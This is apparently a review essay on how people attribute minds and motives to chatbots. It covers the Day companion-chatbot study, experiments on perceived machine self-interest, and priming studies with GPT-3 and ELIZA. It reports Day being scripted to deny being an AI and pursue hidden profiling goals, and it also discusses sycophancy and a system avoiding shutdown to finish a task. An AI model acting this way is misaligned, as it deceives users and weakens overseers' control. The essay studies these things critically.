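Philosophers disagree about whether the intentional stance fits chatbots and, if it does, what has the beliefs and desires. A language model can play many characters, including the helpful assistant that most users meet. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* notes that a change of context easily alters what a model appears to believe, and that models often treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. If a model plays a flat-earther in one conversation and an astronomer in the next, it is easy to say what each character believes but not what the model itself believes.

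Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, argue that the mind, if there is one, belongs to the character. They start from Dennett's later view that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them is the best way to predict its behaviour accurately and efficiently. Most fictional characters do not meet this standard. When two friends play Dungeons and Dragons, one as a queen and the other as a bard, we can predict the queen's behaviour from her love of order. But we can predict it just as well by considering the player, who wants to enjoy the game and knows how the queen would behave. Considering the player also explains what happens when the player stops to argue about the rules, so we need not suppose that the queen has a mind of her own.

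The same reasoning would rule out a chatbot's character having beliefs and desires if the model behind it were like the player. Keeling and Street think it is not, partly because different copies of a model, or even different models, may produce successive replies in one conversation. They also cite early evidence that, outside conversations between a user and an assistant, trained models continue text in ways that don't make sense as the behaviour of someone with goals. In their view, the model has no unified psychology that could explain the character's behaviour, so the character's own beliefs and desires explain it best.

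The philosopher Jonathan Birch, whose argument Keeling and Street discuss, thinks that a chatbot's lasting character is an illusion. He argues that each step in a conversation is a separate computation, perhaps in a different data centre, and that only the written record connects the steps. Keeling and Street reply that the character exists in the conversation and not inside any one copy of the model. They compare it with Wilson, the volleyball that a castaway befriends in the film *Cast Away*. Users who disagree about whether a chatbot will refuse a request can find out by making it, but if two castaways invented different personalities for Wilson, nothing the ball did would show either to be wrong.

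That comparison shows that predictions about a chatbot can be wrong, but so can predictions about the weather. Keeling and Street also have to show that beliefs and desires predict its replies better than facts about its training and instructions do. They point out that users prefer psychological explanations, but most users know too little about training to try anything else. They also accept that when a user just tells a model to be a pirate, its training and instructions may be enough to explain its replies. To test their view, researchers could ask one group to predict a chatbot's replies from a description of its character's aims, and another to predict them from its training and instructions. Even if the first group did better, this would not show that the character is conscious, and Keeling and Street do not claim that it is.

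*AI and World Models* (2026) rejects intentional explanations altogether. It holds that a language model contains no beliefs, feelings or consciousness, and that the human habit of taking the intentional stance misleads users. It argues that users could know better, because a model will accurately deny being conscious if asked. But it also says that companies probably trained models to give this answer, which would make the denial weak evidence. Even if the model contains no beliefs, this does not refute Keeling and Street, who do not place the character's mind inside the model. Freire and colleagues describe a narrower dispute about whether language models have communicative intentions, which irony requires. Some philosophers deny that they do, while Attah argues that models may have such intentions in a weak sense that depends on the range of choices open to the system.

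This dispute affects how we should read the experiments. Chen and colleagues asked about "language models", Lee and Hahn asked about Allen, and Rao and colleagues asked about an AI companion. A participant who thinks of Allen as a character could consistently say that Allen wanted to be kind and that language models have no intentions. Researchers could find out how common this is by asking the same people about a named chatbot and about the model that produces its replies.

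## A month with a chatbot that had undisclosed conversational aims

In the irony experiment, researchers scripted both Allen and the AI companion, and participants spent little time with either. Someone who talks to a chatbot for weeks has more evidence about whether it is trying to achieve something. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) built a companion chatbot called Day and had 22 adults chat with it for about a month. They gave Day aims for its conversations and did not tell participants about them until an interview at the end.

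### How the researchers built in the aims

Day ran on two language models. At the start of each session, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro read the participant's whole chat history and wrote a plan. The plan contained a psychological profile of the participant, advice on how to talk to them, some shared memories and three or four goals for the conversation. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 then wrote Day's replies, following this plan and a fixed set of instructions.

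The researchers had Gemini plan in one of two styles. For the "vertical" style, they told it to look for deep psychological patterns and stay with a few topics. For the "horizontal" style, they told it to look for gaps in what Day knew about the person and fill them with new topics. Some goals were very personal. One participant had called the coffee she disliked but drank every day her "liquid responsibility", and Gemini set a goal of exploring what this ritual meant to her. Gemini's plan for another participant included finding the roots of their guilt.

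Claude had the same fixed instructions in both styles. It was to play a human friend with a body, never admit to being an AI, say when it was bored, and ask for more when someone gave a short answer. This overlap makes the two styles harder to compare. Yun and colleagues describe getting bored as part of the horizontal style, but their published instructions include it in both.

Day used a vertical style until 22 July 2025, a horizontal style until 22 August, and then the vertical style again. Because the style depended on the date, 18 of the 22 participants experienced both, with no warning of the change. Any difference they noticed could also be due to how long they had known Day or what they were talking about.

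### What participants saw and when

Participants knew from the consent form that Day was an AI that imitated human behaviour, and that other people might read their chats. During the month they saw only the chat window. Day's replies sometimes contradicted the form. When one participant asked how an AI could eat pizza, Day replied that it wasn't an AI, just her friend. The study required 40 minutes of chatting, but participants chatted for 3.4 hours on average.

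The interview lasted about 40 minutes and had three stages. Participants first reread their own chats, highlighted messages that struck them and explained why. During this stage, the interviewer revealed nothing about how Day worked. Participants then read anonymous excerpts from other people's chats, which led some to wonder whether replies they had taken as personal followed a pattern. Finally, the interviewer showed them the profile, advice, memories and goals that Gemini had written about them.

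### Pressure and takeovers

Half of the participants (11 of 22) said Day sometimes seemed to have its own agenda, mainly because of the way it asked questions. Persistent questions felt like pressure. One woman felt "pushed" and wanted time to relax, but Day kept returning to law school when she tried to change the subject. Another said she was mostly just responding and that Day had more control than she did.

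Sudden changes of topic seemed more like a takeover of the conversation. One man complained that horizontal Day changed the subject every five answers. But a woman who tended to dwell on her problems was glad when Day said it was more curious about something else. She said ChatGPT would have agreed with her and let her spiral. This was what she meant when she said Day had "a mind of its own", so she both saw agency in the chatbot and approved of it.

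Persistence could also make Day seem *less* like an agent. Eight participants said Day felt fake when it returned to old topics. Perhaps the first few returns to a topic suggested that Day had a motive, but further repetition made it seem scripted, as when a friend asks about law school every evening in much the same words and seems not to be listening. The paper does not report how often Day had repeated itself when people changed their minds.

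When one man tried to drop a subject, Day replied, "Come on, that's it? I'm invested now..." He remembered this as one of the first moments when Day seemed different from an ordinary tool. But the reply was among the most heavily scripted things Day said. It closely follows an example in the fixed instructions, which suggest answering a dull remark with "C'mon, that's it?"

### Four dimensions of agency

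Two researchers coded the interview transcripts line by line, using rules they had developed from the first six. They looked for four dimensions of agency and noted whether each passage placed the agency in the participant, in Day or in the interaction between them. A passage could receive several codes. These are examples of agency that participants saw in Day:

| Dimension | Meaning | Example |
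|---|---|---|
| Intention | Forming goals or plans | A man thought that Day was trying to impress him |
| Execution | Acting in a way that has effects | A man and his girlfriend went to a bookstore after Day suggested it |
| Adaptation | Adjusting to feedback or circumstances | A man felt that Day's replies "matched my energy" |
| Delimitation | Setting or recognising limits | Day refused to play along when a woman was trolling it |

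The framework helps describe who steers a conversation and shows that control can be divided. The woman who felt pushed, for example, wanted more control during the chats but hoped Day could have more say in when they started and ended.

The study is less useful for finding out whether people believe a chatbot has intentions. Its coding rules count it as intention when Day suggests a topic or follows up on an earlier remark. A participant who says "it asked about my thesis again" could so receive the same code as one who says "it wanted to know how my thesis was going", though only the second mentions a wish. The method that de Graaf and Malle used for robots would separate these two remarks.

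Delimitation has a similar problem. Yun and colleagues think Day's refusals came from either Anthropic's default instructions or its safety training. Participants generally described the refusals as Day setting its own boundaries, but one more accurately called them a reminder that Day was "an AI with rules".

### After the disclosure

All 22 participants saw their conversations differently once they had read Day's plans. Eleven became more critical of moments when Day had seemed to learn from them. One of them had thought that Day "learned I didn't want to go deeper", then found out that the horizontal style never went deeper with anyone. Three participants laughed at themselves for having changed their behaviour to influence Day. Sixteen still credited Day with adapting to them, including at least five of the eleven who had become more critical.

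Participants also continued to say that Day "wanted depth" or "decided to move on". The original paper does not report how many spoke this way. Yun, Taranova and colleagues (2026) later discussed the same interviews, along with two related studies, in *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras*. They write as if every participant spoke this way, and conclude that knowing how a system works does not simply replace the experience of talking to it.

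The way the researchers disclosed the strategy may have encouraged this language. The screens had headings such as "Conversation Goals" and "Shared Memories", and the interviewers asked whether Day now felt "more or less agentic". If someone has just read that Day's goal was to deepen its understanding of her, and then says it wanted depth, she is only paraphrasing the screen. It would be more surprising if people still talked this way after reading the researchers' instructions to Gemini, with no mention of Day having goals.

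Some participants were probably speaking figuratively, like Dennett's electrician talking about lightning. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) interviewed 20 people about their chats with Day, 19 of whom also took part in the study of its agenda. Thirteen of the 20 agreed that AI can understand human values, but only seven agreed that it can have them. If nearly everyone said that Day wanted things, many must have said so without agreeing that an AI can have human values. They may still have believed that Day had wishes, because having human values involves more than having a wish.

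Other reactions are harder to explain as figures of speech. One man stopped trolling Day because it "felt like I was being mean to someone". Another participant thought she had hurt Day's feelings and needed to make up for it. Both reactions affected what the participants did or wanted to do, although readers can also feel sorry for a character in a novel without believing the character exists.

A third woman dismissed the disclosure, saying nobody needs to know how a vacuum cleaner works to use one. Yet she called Day "he", and said she answered its questions with questions of her own so that "he would work for me, not me for him". Yun and colleagues call this combination *pragmatic anthropomorphism*: treating an AI as a social partner while remembering that it is artificial.

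It is less clear whether participants shifted their attention to the people who had designed Day. One man approved of the design because it saved him from "talking to a wet blanket". The woman who had felt pushed instead concluded that Day had been "the mastermind of our conversation". Disclosure apparently made Day seem more calculating to her, although researchers had chosen the strategy and Gemini had written the goals.

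The paper does not report how many people attributed the aims to the researchers, and none of its example questions covered this. The interviewers were also part of the research project, so participants may have found it awkward to accuse the designers of manipulating them. The same people could think about developers when a question mentioned them. In *AI and My Values*, 17 of the 20 worried about companies using such technology to build profiles of people's values. But the woman who had called Day a mastermind said that "Day was taking notes" when she described how it collected information.

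### An agenda that really existed

The 11 participants who sensed an agenda were partly right. Day's replies followed goals that participants had not chosen and did not know about, and Gemini was in effect taking notes on them. The only doubtful part of their description was that the agenda was Day's own, since it came from the researchers' instructions.

A participant who suspected that Day's curiosity served someone else's purpose would have been partly right, because the researchers also used the chats to test how well AI could infer people's values. *AI and My Values* emphasises that Day's system prompt did not mention extracting values. That is true of the fixed instructions, but the instructions Gemini received for the vertical style included a question about the person's "core motivations, fears, values".

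People could sense an agenda and still misunderstand it. When the researchers switched styles, some participants thought Day was just having an off day. Such explanations can lead to wrong predictions. Someone who believed Day had learned to avoid painful subjects would have expected it to keep avoiding them, but from 22 August the vertical style would have brought them back. Users of commercial chatbots sometimes have a better chance of recognising a company's influence. In *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026), people with AI companions described the company's changes as more disruptive than any other outside influence.

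We also can't treat 11 out of 22 as a measure of how well people detect hidden aims, because nobody in the study talked to a version of Day without them. It's quite possible that half of a comparison group would also have reported an agenda, since the fixed instructions alone told Day to bring up new topics and learn more about its friend. In that case, the result would only show how people react to a chatbot that asks a lot of questions.

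### What interviews add to rating scales

People with different opinions of a chatbot can give it the same agency score. The interviews show these differences, as when one participant felt pushed by Day while another was grateful for a change of subject. They also show which replies participants had in mind, so researchers can compare those replies with the instructions behind them, as with the man who was startled by "that's it?" This is an advantage over the short-exposure experiments, which relied on ratings.

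Interviews can also show that a person holds a particular combination of opinions. The woman who compared Day to a vacuum cleaner seemed quite sure of both her opinions, but she might have looked undecided on a slider like the one in the iCub study.

But we can't tell from 22 interviews how common these reactions are. Even in a random sample, 11 out of 22 would be compatible with anything from about 28 to 72 per cent of the population seeing an agenda, and the researchers recruited through personal and professional networks. The participants' average age was 24, and several studied or worked in computing. The count may be too low, because people chose which messages to discuss and some may have sensed an agenda without mentioning it. It may also be too high, because knowing that they were in a study may have made people look for a purpose behind Day's questions. One participant said that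 she had told Day more about herself than she would tell other AI systems because she knew the research was about values. In their article on phenomenology, Yun and colleagues accept that such methods provide depth and that researchers also need quantitative measures to learn about whole populations.

The interviews also cannot isolate the effect of the disclosure. By the time participants saw Day's goals, they had spent 20 minutes rereading their own chats and another 10 reading other people's. Some had already begun to suspect a pattern and might have become just as critical without the disclosure.

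## The assumption that a machine has no self-interest

Half of the people who chatted with Day thought it had an agenda. But researchers who studied simpler machines before ChatGPT mostly found that people saw weaker motives in a machine than in a person who did the same thing, and often judged the machine less harshly as a result.

### Messages about how and why

Kim and Duhachek (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Persuasion*, started from construal-level theory, which holds that people can think about an action abstractly, in terms of why someone does it, or concretely, in terms of how. For example, "protecting your health" and "rubbing in some cream" can describe the same action. Kim and Duhachek argued that people see no autonomous goals or intentions in an artificial agent, so they pay attention to how it serves humans, not why. If so, concrete messages from a machine should persuade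 people more than abstract ones. Several studies with a total of 1,668 participants supported this prediction.

Boston University's research summary *Artificial intelligence and persuasion* describes one of these studies. Participants browsed a website where either an artificial or a human doctor gave concrete or abstract arguments for using sunscreen, and the participants then said whether they intended to use it. Concrete arguments worked significantly better than abstract ones for the artificial doctor, but the type of argument made no difference for the human doctor.

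The effects also depended on how much the artificial agent could learn on its own, an ability that Kim and Duhachek say conflicts with people's usual ideas about machines. People who have heard that language models learn from text may therefore react differently to a chatbot.

*When AI Chatbots Ask for Donations* (2025) repeated the comparison with a chatbot called CharityGPT. In its first study, 277 people in China imagined visiting a charity's website and read a scripted message from either the chatbot or a human employee. The abstract message was about a greener planet for future generations. The concrete one described a plan to plant a million saplings in a particular desert, with two forestry workers to check on them. These are the average ratings out of 7:

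| | Concrete message | Abstract message |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the charity, chatbot | 5.78 | 5.45 |
| Trust in the charity, human | 5.32 | 5.65 |
| Willingness to donate, chatbot | 5.95 | 5.59 |
| Willingness to donate, human | 5.48 | 5.72 |

The chatbot had a clear advantage over the human with the concrete message, as Kim and Duhachek would predict. But its disadvantage in trust with the abstract message was not statistically significant. The paper suggests that people may simply expect chatbots to be good with facts, which would produce the same pattern even if nobody had any view about the chatbot's goals.

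These studies also don't show that people consider machines unselfish. Someone who sees no goals in a machine should see no kind intentions in it either.

### Good and bad offers

In *Bad News?*, Garvey, Kim and Duhachek (2022) studied both selfish and kind intentions. When an offer was worse than expected, people responded better if it came from an AI than from a human. They were more likely to buy, more satisfied and more willing to use the company again. The authors' example of such an offer is an Uber ride home that costs three times as much as the ride out. When an offer was better than expected, people responded better if it came from a human.

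Garvey and colleagues attribute both results to perceived intentions. People thought the AI had weaker personal intentions than the human, so they saw less selfishness behind its bad offers and less kindness behind its good ones. Their summary for marketers gives the direction of these effects but not their size.

The reversal is good evidence for some explanation of this kind, because if people simply liked dealing with machines, they should have preferred the AI for good offers too. But people may also assume that an algorithm applies the same rule to everyone, so that neither a high price nor a low one is personal. A customer could believe this and still know that Uber profits from the high price.

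A machine seems to lose some of its advantage when it is made to look human. Garvey and colleagues found that people gave a human-like robot more credit for a good offer because they saw stronger intentions in it. According to UTS, the Australian university where Kim worked, human-like features or a human name made people less likely to accept unfair offers from an AI.

In two other sets of experiments, human-likeness made CharityGPT's abstract messages more credible but made the sales robots in *Humans Vs. Service Robots as Social Actors in Persuasion Settings* seem less sincere. This would make sense if people who see intentions in a machine guess them from its job, since a charity worker presumably wants to help and a salesperson wants to sell something.

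### Outrage at a biased algorithm

Bigman, Wilson and colleagues measured perceived motives more directly in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, an early version of which they presented in 2019, well before ChatGPT. In the second of their eight studies, they analysed answers from 770 Americans who had read about a technology company that hired almost no women because the screener of its applications rated women lower than men. Some participants read that the screener was a human resources specialist, and others that it was a self-learning algorithm.

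To rate the screener's motive, participants said how strongly they agreed, from 0 to 100, that it was sexist and prejudiced, disliked women, and did not want to hire them for skilled jobs. The average was 59 for the algorithm and 75 for the human. Participants were also less outraged by the algorithm's discrimination than by the human's (61 compared with 73).

The team used *mediation analysis* to test whether the difference in perceived motive could account for the difference in outrage. The gap in perceived prejudice between the human and the algorithm was 15.3 points. Among people who had read about the same kind of screener, each extra point of perceived prejudice went with 0.85 points more outrage. Multiplying the two numbers gives 13.0 points, slightly more than the whole 12.3-point gap in outrage.

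So perceived prejudice could explain the entire difference, but the calculation doesn't prove that it did. People may have called the algorithm sexist because they were already angry about it.

The seventh study was a better test because the researchers tried to change the perceived motive themselves. The 737 participants read about a discriminatory algorithm. One version of the text described it as "just like a human being", with its own tastes and preferences, and the other described it as a tool that computes information. The human-like description raised perceived prejudice from 46 to 60. Based on the link between prejudice and outrage in this study, outrage should have risen by about 9 points, but it was 52 in both groups. Bigman and colleagues conclude that the human-like description also reduced outrage in some other way, which they don't identify. Another possibility is that perceived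 motives affect outrage less than the second study suggested.

In the sixth study, 783 participants read about a human or an algorithm, and some learned about the company that had made the algorithm. They gave these average ratings on seven-point scales:

| Who discriminated | Perceived prejudice | Outrage |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 5.10 | 5.85 |
| Algorithm from a company known for treating women badly | 5.05 | 5.83 |
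| Algorithm, maker not described | 4.20 | 5.52 |
| Algorithm from a company known for treating women well | 3.79 | 4.96 |

Participants attributed as much prejudice to an algorithm from a sexist company as to a human. They may have meant that the programmers had built their own attitudes into it, since calling an algorithm "sexist" doesn't necessarily mean that it dislikes anyone. Even when participants knew nothing about its makers, they rated the algorithm's prejudice slightly above the middle of the scale on average. People in these studies attributed less motive to an algorithm than to a person, but they still attributed some.

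Participants were also angry at the company that used the algorithm. In the third study, even before they heard about any discrimination, they were angrier at a company that screened applications with an algorithm than at one that used a human (24 compared with 11 out of 100). After they heard about it, the ratings were 65 for the company with the algorithm and 60 for the one with the human, not a significant difference. The fourth study included companies whose screening favoured women, and participants thought better of such a company when a human had done the screening (51 compared with 42). Algorithms therefore received less credit as well as less blame, as in the research on offers.

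Among 155 employees of Norwegian technology companies, the difference in outrage was larger for people who said they knew more about AI, so ignorance of the technology doesn't seem to explain it.

But another team that also included Bigman found the opposite. In four studies reported in *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022), 1,252 participants thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who did the same thing. The abstract does not explain the reversal. So even before ChatGPT, it was unclear whether people generally see less prejudice in algorithms.

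### Splitting money through a language model

More recent research with language models gives little support to the idea that people forgive a machine's selfish offers. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, used two games that economists often use to study fairness. In the dictator game, one person splits a sum of money and the other has to accept the split. In September 2025, 1,153 British participants judged every split of £10, from giving the other person nothing to giving them everything. About half judged splits made by a person, and the rest judged those made by a language model to which a person had delegated the decision.

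Participants rated each split from −1 (very socially inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate). They could earn a bonus by matching the most common answer, so the ratings show what they thought other people would say. Selfish splits seemed less acceptable when they came from the language model, which is the opposite of what we would expect if people excused machines for selfishness. The rating was about 0.10 lower when the model gave the other person nothing and 0.21 lower when it gave them £4.

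However, the rating for an equal split was also 0.20 lower when the model made it, although an equal split is not selfish. Much of the difference probably comes from a dislike of leaving such decisions to a machine. Suspicion of selfishness may explain some of the rest, since the gap was larger for splits that favoured the model's own side than for generous ones.

The second game was the ultimatum game, in which the other person can reject the offer and leave both sides with nothing. In October 2025, 1,505 Americans judged how appropriate a rejection would be. For unfair offers, their judgments did not differ significantly between offers from a person and offers from a language model. But they thought it more appropriate to reject a generous offer from a model than from a person. These results fit the earlier finding that machines get less credit for good offers, but not the finding that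 people are more lenient about machines' bad offers.

Niszczota and Antoniou also describe two experiments from 2025 in which people played the ultimatum game themselves. Dvorak and colleagues found that people demanded a larger minimum share when a language model made the offer. Borthakur and colleagues found that people were more likely to reject a disadvantageous offer from an AI, and felt worse after receiving one.

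Attitudes may have changed since the earlier research, but the experiments also differed in what they told participants. In the Uber example, a customer can easily see the price as the system's output without thinking about who profits. Niszczota and Antoniou told participants that the model was acting for a person, who would keep whatever it did not give away. They think people are more likely to resent a human for hiding behind a machine than to suspect the machine of working for itself. This is plausible, but they did not ask participants about motives. A direct test would give all participants the same bad offer from a chatbot, tell only half of them who profits, and ask everyone whose interests they think the offer serves.

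### Playing against a robot

People might become more suspicious of a machine when they compete with it for money. In *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* (Kawai, Miyake and colleagues, 2023), people in Japan played a game against a human, a small robot and a computer. In each of ten rounds, the player and the opponent each chose either "I want more" or "I will give it over to my partner". Each cell shows the player's payoff in yen, followed by the opponent's.

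| | Opponent wants more | Opponent gives |
|---|---|---|
| Player wants more | −10, −10 | 100, 20 |
| Player gives | 20, 100 | 0, 0 |

The researchers falsely told players that previous participants had earned 500 yen on average. Every opponent chose "I want more" six times and gave way four times, in random order. A player who always chose "I want more" would therefore earn 340 yen, and only someone who guessed the opponent's choice correctly in all ten rounds could earn more than 500, so players were bound to be disappointed.

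After each game, players rated how responsible they and their opponent each were for the player's low earnings. On average, they held themselves more responsible than they held any of the three opponents. Kawai and colleagues subtracted one rating from the other to measure how much each player blamed the opponent, and compared the result with perceived agency and experience. They analysed the answers of 48 players.

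Players who saw more agency in the robot blamed it less (a correlation of −0.43). This seems to conflict with the 2007 survey by Gray and colleagues, in which people thought characters with more agency deserved more punishment. But respondents in that survey knew the character had caused a death, while players in the game had to work out whose fault the result was. Kawai and colleagues suggest that players assumed a robot with high agency was competent, so they looked for the mistake in their own play.

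Cause and effect could also run the other way. Players rated the robot's agency before and after the game, and those who thought they had played badly may have concluded that the robot was clever. Their earlier ratings had no significant correlation with blame, which fits this explanation.

Perceived experience had the opposite relationship. Players who thought the robot more capable of feeling held it more responsible (correlation 0.34). The experience score included desire, while the agency score included planning, thought and memory. People may therefore blame a machine more when they think it wants something, not just when they think it can plan. That would fit an account based on selfish motives, but one correlation among 48 people is weak evidence for it.

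For the computer, neither agency (−0.23) nor experience (0.28) correlated significantly with blame. Both correlations were in the same direction as for the robot, and the differences between the two machines are too small for a sample of this size to show that people judge robots and computers differently.

The researchers had also told players that the money the robot or the computer won would pay for its further development, so in principle the machines had a stake in the game. But the researchers did not ask the players whether they thought a machine was choosing "I want more" for its own benefit, for its developers' benefit or for no reason at all.

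### From no goals to no deception

Someone who thinks a chatbot has no goals might conclude that it has no selfish goals, and therefore no reason to deceive anyone. This argument depends on what "no goals" means.

Few people seem to think that chatbots have no goals of any kind, which would rule out selfish ones. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of apologies by chatbots, 66 per cent of participants stressed that chatbots lack human qualities such as emotions, consciousness or autonomy, but a system can lack all of these and still work towards a goal someone has given it. Participants in the video experiment by Chen and colleagues seem to have made this distinction, since they apparently rated language models higher for working towards a goal than for having intentions.

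Most people probably believe that a chatbot has no goals *of its own*. *AI versus Human*, a study of social media influencers, found that people saw AI influencers as "heteronomous", meaning that someone else directs them. This doesn't mean that a system will never act as if it were protecting itself. A system that has to finish a long task may avoid being switched off because that would stop it from finishing.

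The inference from "no selfish goals" to "no reason to deceive" is even weaker, because a chatbot can mislead a customer for the company's benefit. The customer loses the same amount of money whether or not the chatbot gains anything. Garvey told the University of Kentucky that the research began with the question of whether people have a "blind spot" that leads them to accept offers from an AI that they would refuse from a human. People with this blind spot judge the offer by whether the machine is selfish and overlook who profits from it.

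A system can also mislead people without anyone intending it to. An algorithm trained on a company's past hiring decisions can learn to rate women lower without disliking them. In the first study by Bigman and colleagues, participants who had just read that the screener systematically gave women lower ratings still thought the algorithm was more objective than the human (51 compared with 25 out of 100). Part of this is reasonable, because one of the three questions was whether the screener was "data-driven", and a biased algorithm can be. But the other two were whether it relied on facts and whether it was unaffected by personal opinions. Someone who answers yes to these may easily forget that the ratings were unfair.

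Chatbots often mislead people by being *sycophantic*, agreeing with users or flattering them too much. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), researchers made a chatbot take a sycophantic stance when people discussed a personal conflict with it, and explained afterwards that this stance was not a real judgment of what had happened. A participant who left the conversation more convinced of being right would have been misled, even though the chatbot had nothing to gain. As the title indicates, warning labels changed what people thought of the chatbot but not how much it influenced them.

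People can notice this kind of bias and still trust a chatbot. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, had participants decide how much to donate to charity after talking to a language model, to another person or to nobody. Participants thought the language models were more sycophantic than the human advisers, but also more trustworthy. They may have trusted the models because they saw no selfish motive behind the flattery. But the models also gave more facts and justified their recommendations more often, which could equally explain the trust. Donations did not differ between the three groups.

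## Telling users that a chatbot is caring, manipulative or without motives

Most of the experiments on self-interest compared a machine with a human. Researchers can isolate the effect of a supposed motive by giving everyone the same chatbot and changing only what they tell people about it. Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023) did this with 310 people and a mental-health chatbot in *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*.

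### Three statements about the same program

Each participant first read one of three statements, or *primes*. According to the paraphrase in Scientific American's *The Assumptions You Bring into Conversation with an AI Bot*, the first group read that the chatbot had no motives and was an ordinary text-completion program. The second read that the chatbot's training had given it empathy. The third read that the chatbot was manipulative and would be nice only to sell a service.

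Participants then chatted for up to half an hour to decide whether they would recommend the chatbot to a friend. Of the 310 participants, 160 talked to GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, and 150 to ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that follows fixed rules and often turns the user's words into a question. Afterwards they chose the motive they thought the chatbot had (none, caring, manipulative or malicious, or other) and rated it from 1 to 7.

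### Who believed the statement

The MIT News press release *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* reports that 88 per cent of the people told that the chatbot was caring believed what they were told, as did 79 per cent of those told that it had no motives, but only 44 per cent of those told that it was manipulative.

The last figure is probably too high. The paper's supplement gives average ratings for the people who saw each motive, and the size of each group can be worked out from these averages. Whole-number ratings from 16 people must average to a multiple of one sixteenth, and every average for the GPT-3 users who saw manipulative motives is such a multiple. The same method gives 78 GPT-3 users who saw caring motives and 63 who saw none. Even if all 16 who saw manipulative motives were among the 52 GPT-3 users who had read the warning, only 31 per cent of those 52 accepted it. The press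 release may measure belief differently.

The 88 per cent must refer to GPT-3, because only 15 of ELIZA's 150 users saw caring motives, although 54 had read that it was caring. If the 79 per cent also refers to GPT-3, at least about 19 of the 52 people warned about manipulation must have decided that the chatbot was caring, because the other groups could not account for all 78 people who did.

### Trust, empathy and effectiveness

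These are the average ratings from GPT-3 users, grouped by the statement they had read:

| | No motives | Caring | Manipulative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 4.59 | 5.13 | 3.81 |
| Empathetic | 4.15 | 5.24 | 3.88 |
| Effective in giving mental-health advice | 3.65 | 4.52 | 3.58 |

The three groups differed significantly in their ratings of empathy, effectiveness and trust. Compared with the statement that the chatbot had no motives, the statement that it was caring raised ratings of empathy and effectiveness by about a point each, and trust by 0.54 points. The warning that it was manipulative hardly changed empathy or effectiveness, but it lowered trust by 0.78 points, a larger change than the caring statement produced.

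So a warning can make people more careful even if few accept it. Ruby Liu, one of the lead authors, told MIT News that people who are told to be suspicious may just become more suspicious in general. Someone who saw no manipulation in the conversation might still hesitate to call the chatbot trustworthy.

The differences are much larger if we group people by the motive they *saw*. The 78 GPT-3 users who saw a caring motive rated its trustworthiness 5.17, and the 16 who saw a manipulative one rated it 2.38. But we can't conclude that seeing a motive caused the rating. Those 16 also found the chatbot more repetitive and more prone to talking nonsense than the other users did, so some may have disliked it first and then decided it was manipulative.

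For ELIZA, the statements made no significant difference to any of the three ratings. Average trust was about 2 in every group, and effectiveness was below 1.3. A warning could hardly have lowered these ratings, but the caring statement could have raised them considerably.

### Why fewer people accepted the warning

MIT News suggests that people may try to see the good in an AI as they do in other people. The warned participants who still decided that GPT-3 was caring are evidence for this. But about as many ELIZA users saw manipulative motives (17) as caring ones (15), so this goodwill apparently depends partly on how the chatbot responds.

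GPT-3 could provide that encouragement by responding kindly to someone's problems. Kindness was also consistent with the warning that the chatbot would be nice in order to sell something, but the chatbot made no sales pitch. Someone who had chatted for half an hour without hearing one had a good reason to doubt the warning, whereas a few sympathetic replies were enough to confirm that the chatbot was caring. The survey also asked people to judge the motive from their own experience, which encouraged them to rely on the conversation.

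People might also doubt that a program can have bad motives, as the older research on machines and self-interest would suggest. This could explain why some of the warned participants saw no motive, but not why others saw a caring one.

The conversation seems the best explanation because it also accounts for ELIZA's users, most of whom saw no motive regardless of what they had read. GPT-3's kindness was compatible with either a caring or a manipulative motive, so a tendency to assume goodwill may have determined how people interpreted it.

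### How a user's suspicion can change the replies

A language model bases each reply on the conversation so far. If a user asks, "You're only after my money, aren't you?", the model may continue the tense exchange with an answer that sounds defensive. The user may take this as a sign of bad intentions and become less friendly still. ELIZA chooses its replies by matching keywords, so a user's tone can affect them much less.

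Pataranutaporn and colleagues looked for such a feedback loop with two programs that score how positive or negative a message is. When people saw manipulative motives in GPT-3, both their messages and its replies became more negative over time, according to both programs. The change was small, at most about a tenth of a point over a typical conversation on a scale from −1 to 1. Conversations with ELIZA showed no such trend.

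The evidence for an upward loop is weaker. When people saw caring motives in GPT-3, its messages became slightly more positive, but the rise was statistically significant with only one of the two programs. The users' own messages didn't become more positive, though they may have been friendly from the start, which a trend over time would not show.

Even the downward trend has another possible explanation, because the analysis groups people by the motive they named *after* the conversation. If a conversation went badly for some other reason, the user might have become irritable and then called the chatbot manipulative. The trend also comes from only 16 people, and the analysis seems to treat their roughly 400 messages as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

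If the loop is real, users may have been responding to differences in the chatbot's replies rather than simply imagining a motive. Although they all used the same program, their conversations differed. A suspicious user who calls the chatbot cold may be describing its replies accurately, and a trusting user who rates its advice highly may have received better advice. Co-author Edward Finn said in ASU News' *Friend or foe?* that mistrust breeds deeper mistrust in these conversations. The suspicious user would still be wrong to think that the chatbot had a plan to sell something, because the coldness came from the exchange itself.

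Researchers could measure how much of the impression comes from the chatbot's replies by showing the transcripts to people who had read none of the three statements. If these readers also saw more manipulation in warned users' conversations, the warning must have changed the replies. If they saw no difference, the warning probably affected only how users interpreted the replies.

### Current chatbots with real aims

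GPT-3 dates from 2020 and is far less capable than the chatbots people use now. Participants agreed quite strongly that it was repetitive (between 5.2 and 5.7 out of 7 in the three groups). A better chatbot might make the caring statement even easier to believe. The downward loop might be weaker, because companies now train chatbots to stay polite when users are rude.

No one seems to have repeated the experiment with the same three statements and a current chatbot. Several experiments from 2026 varied what people learned about a chatbot's aims, but the chatbots really had the aims that people were warned about.

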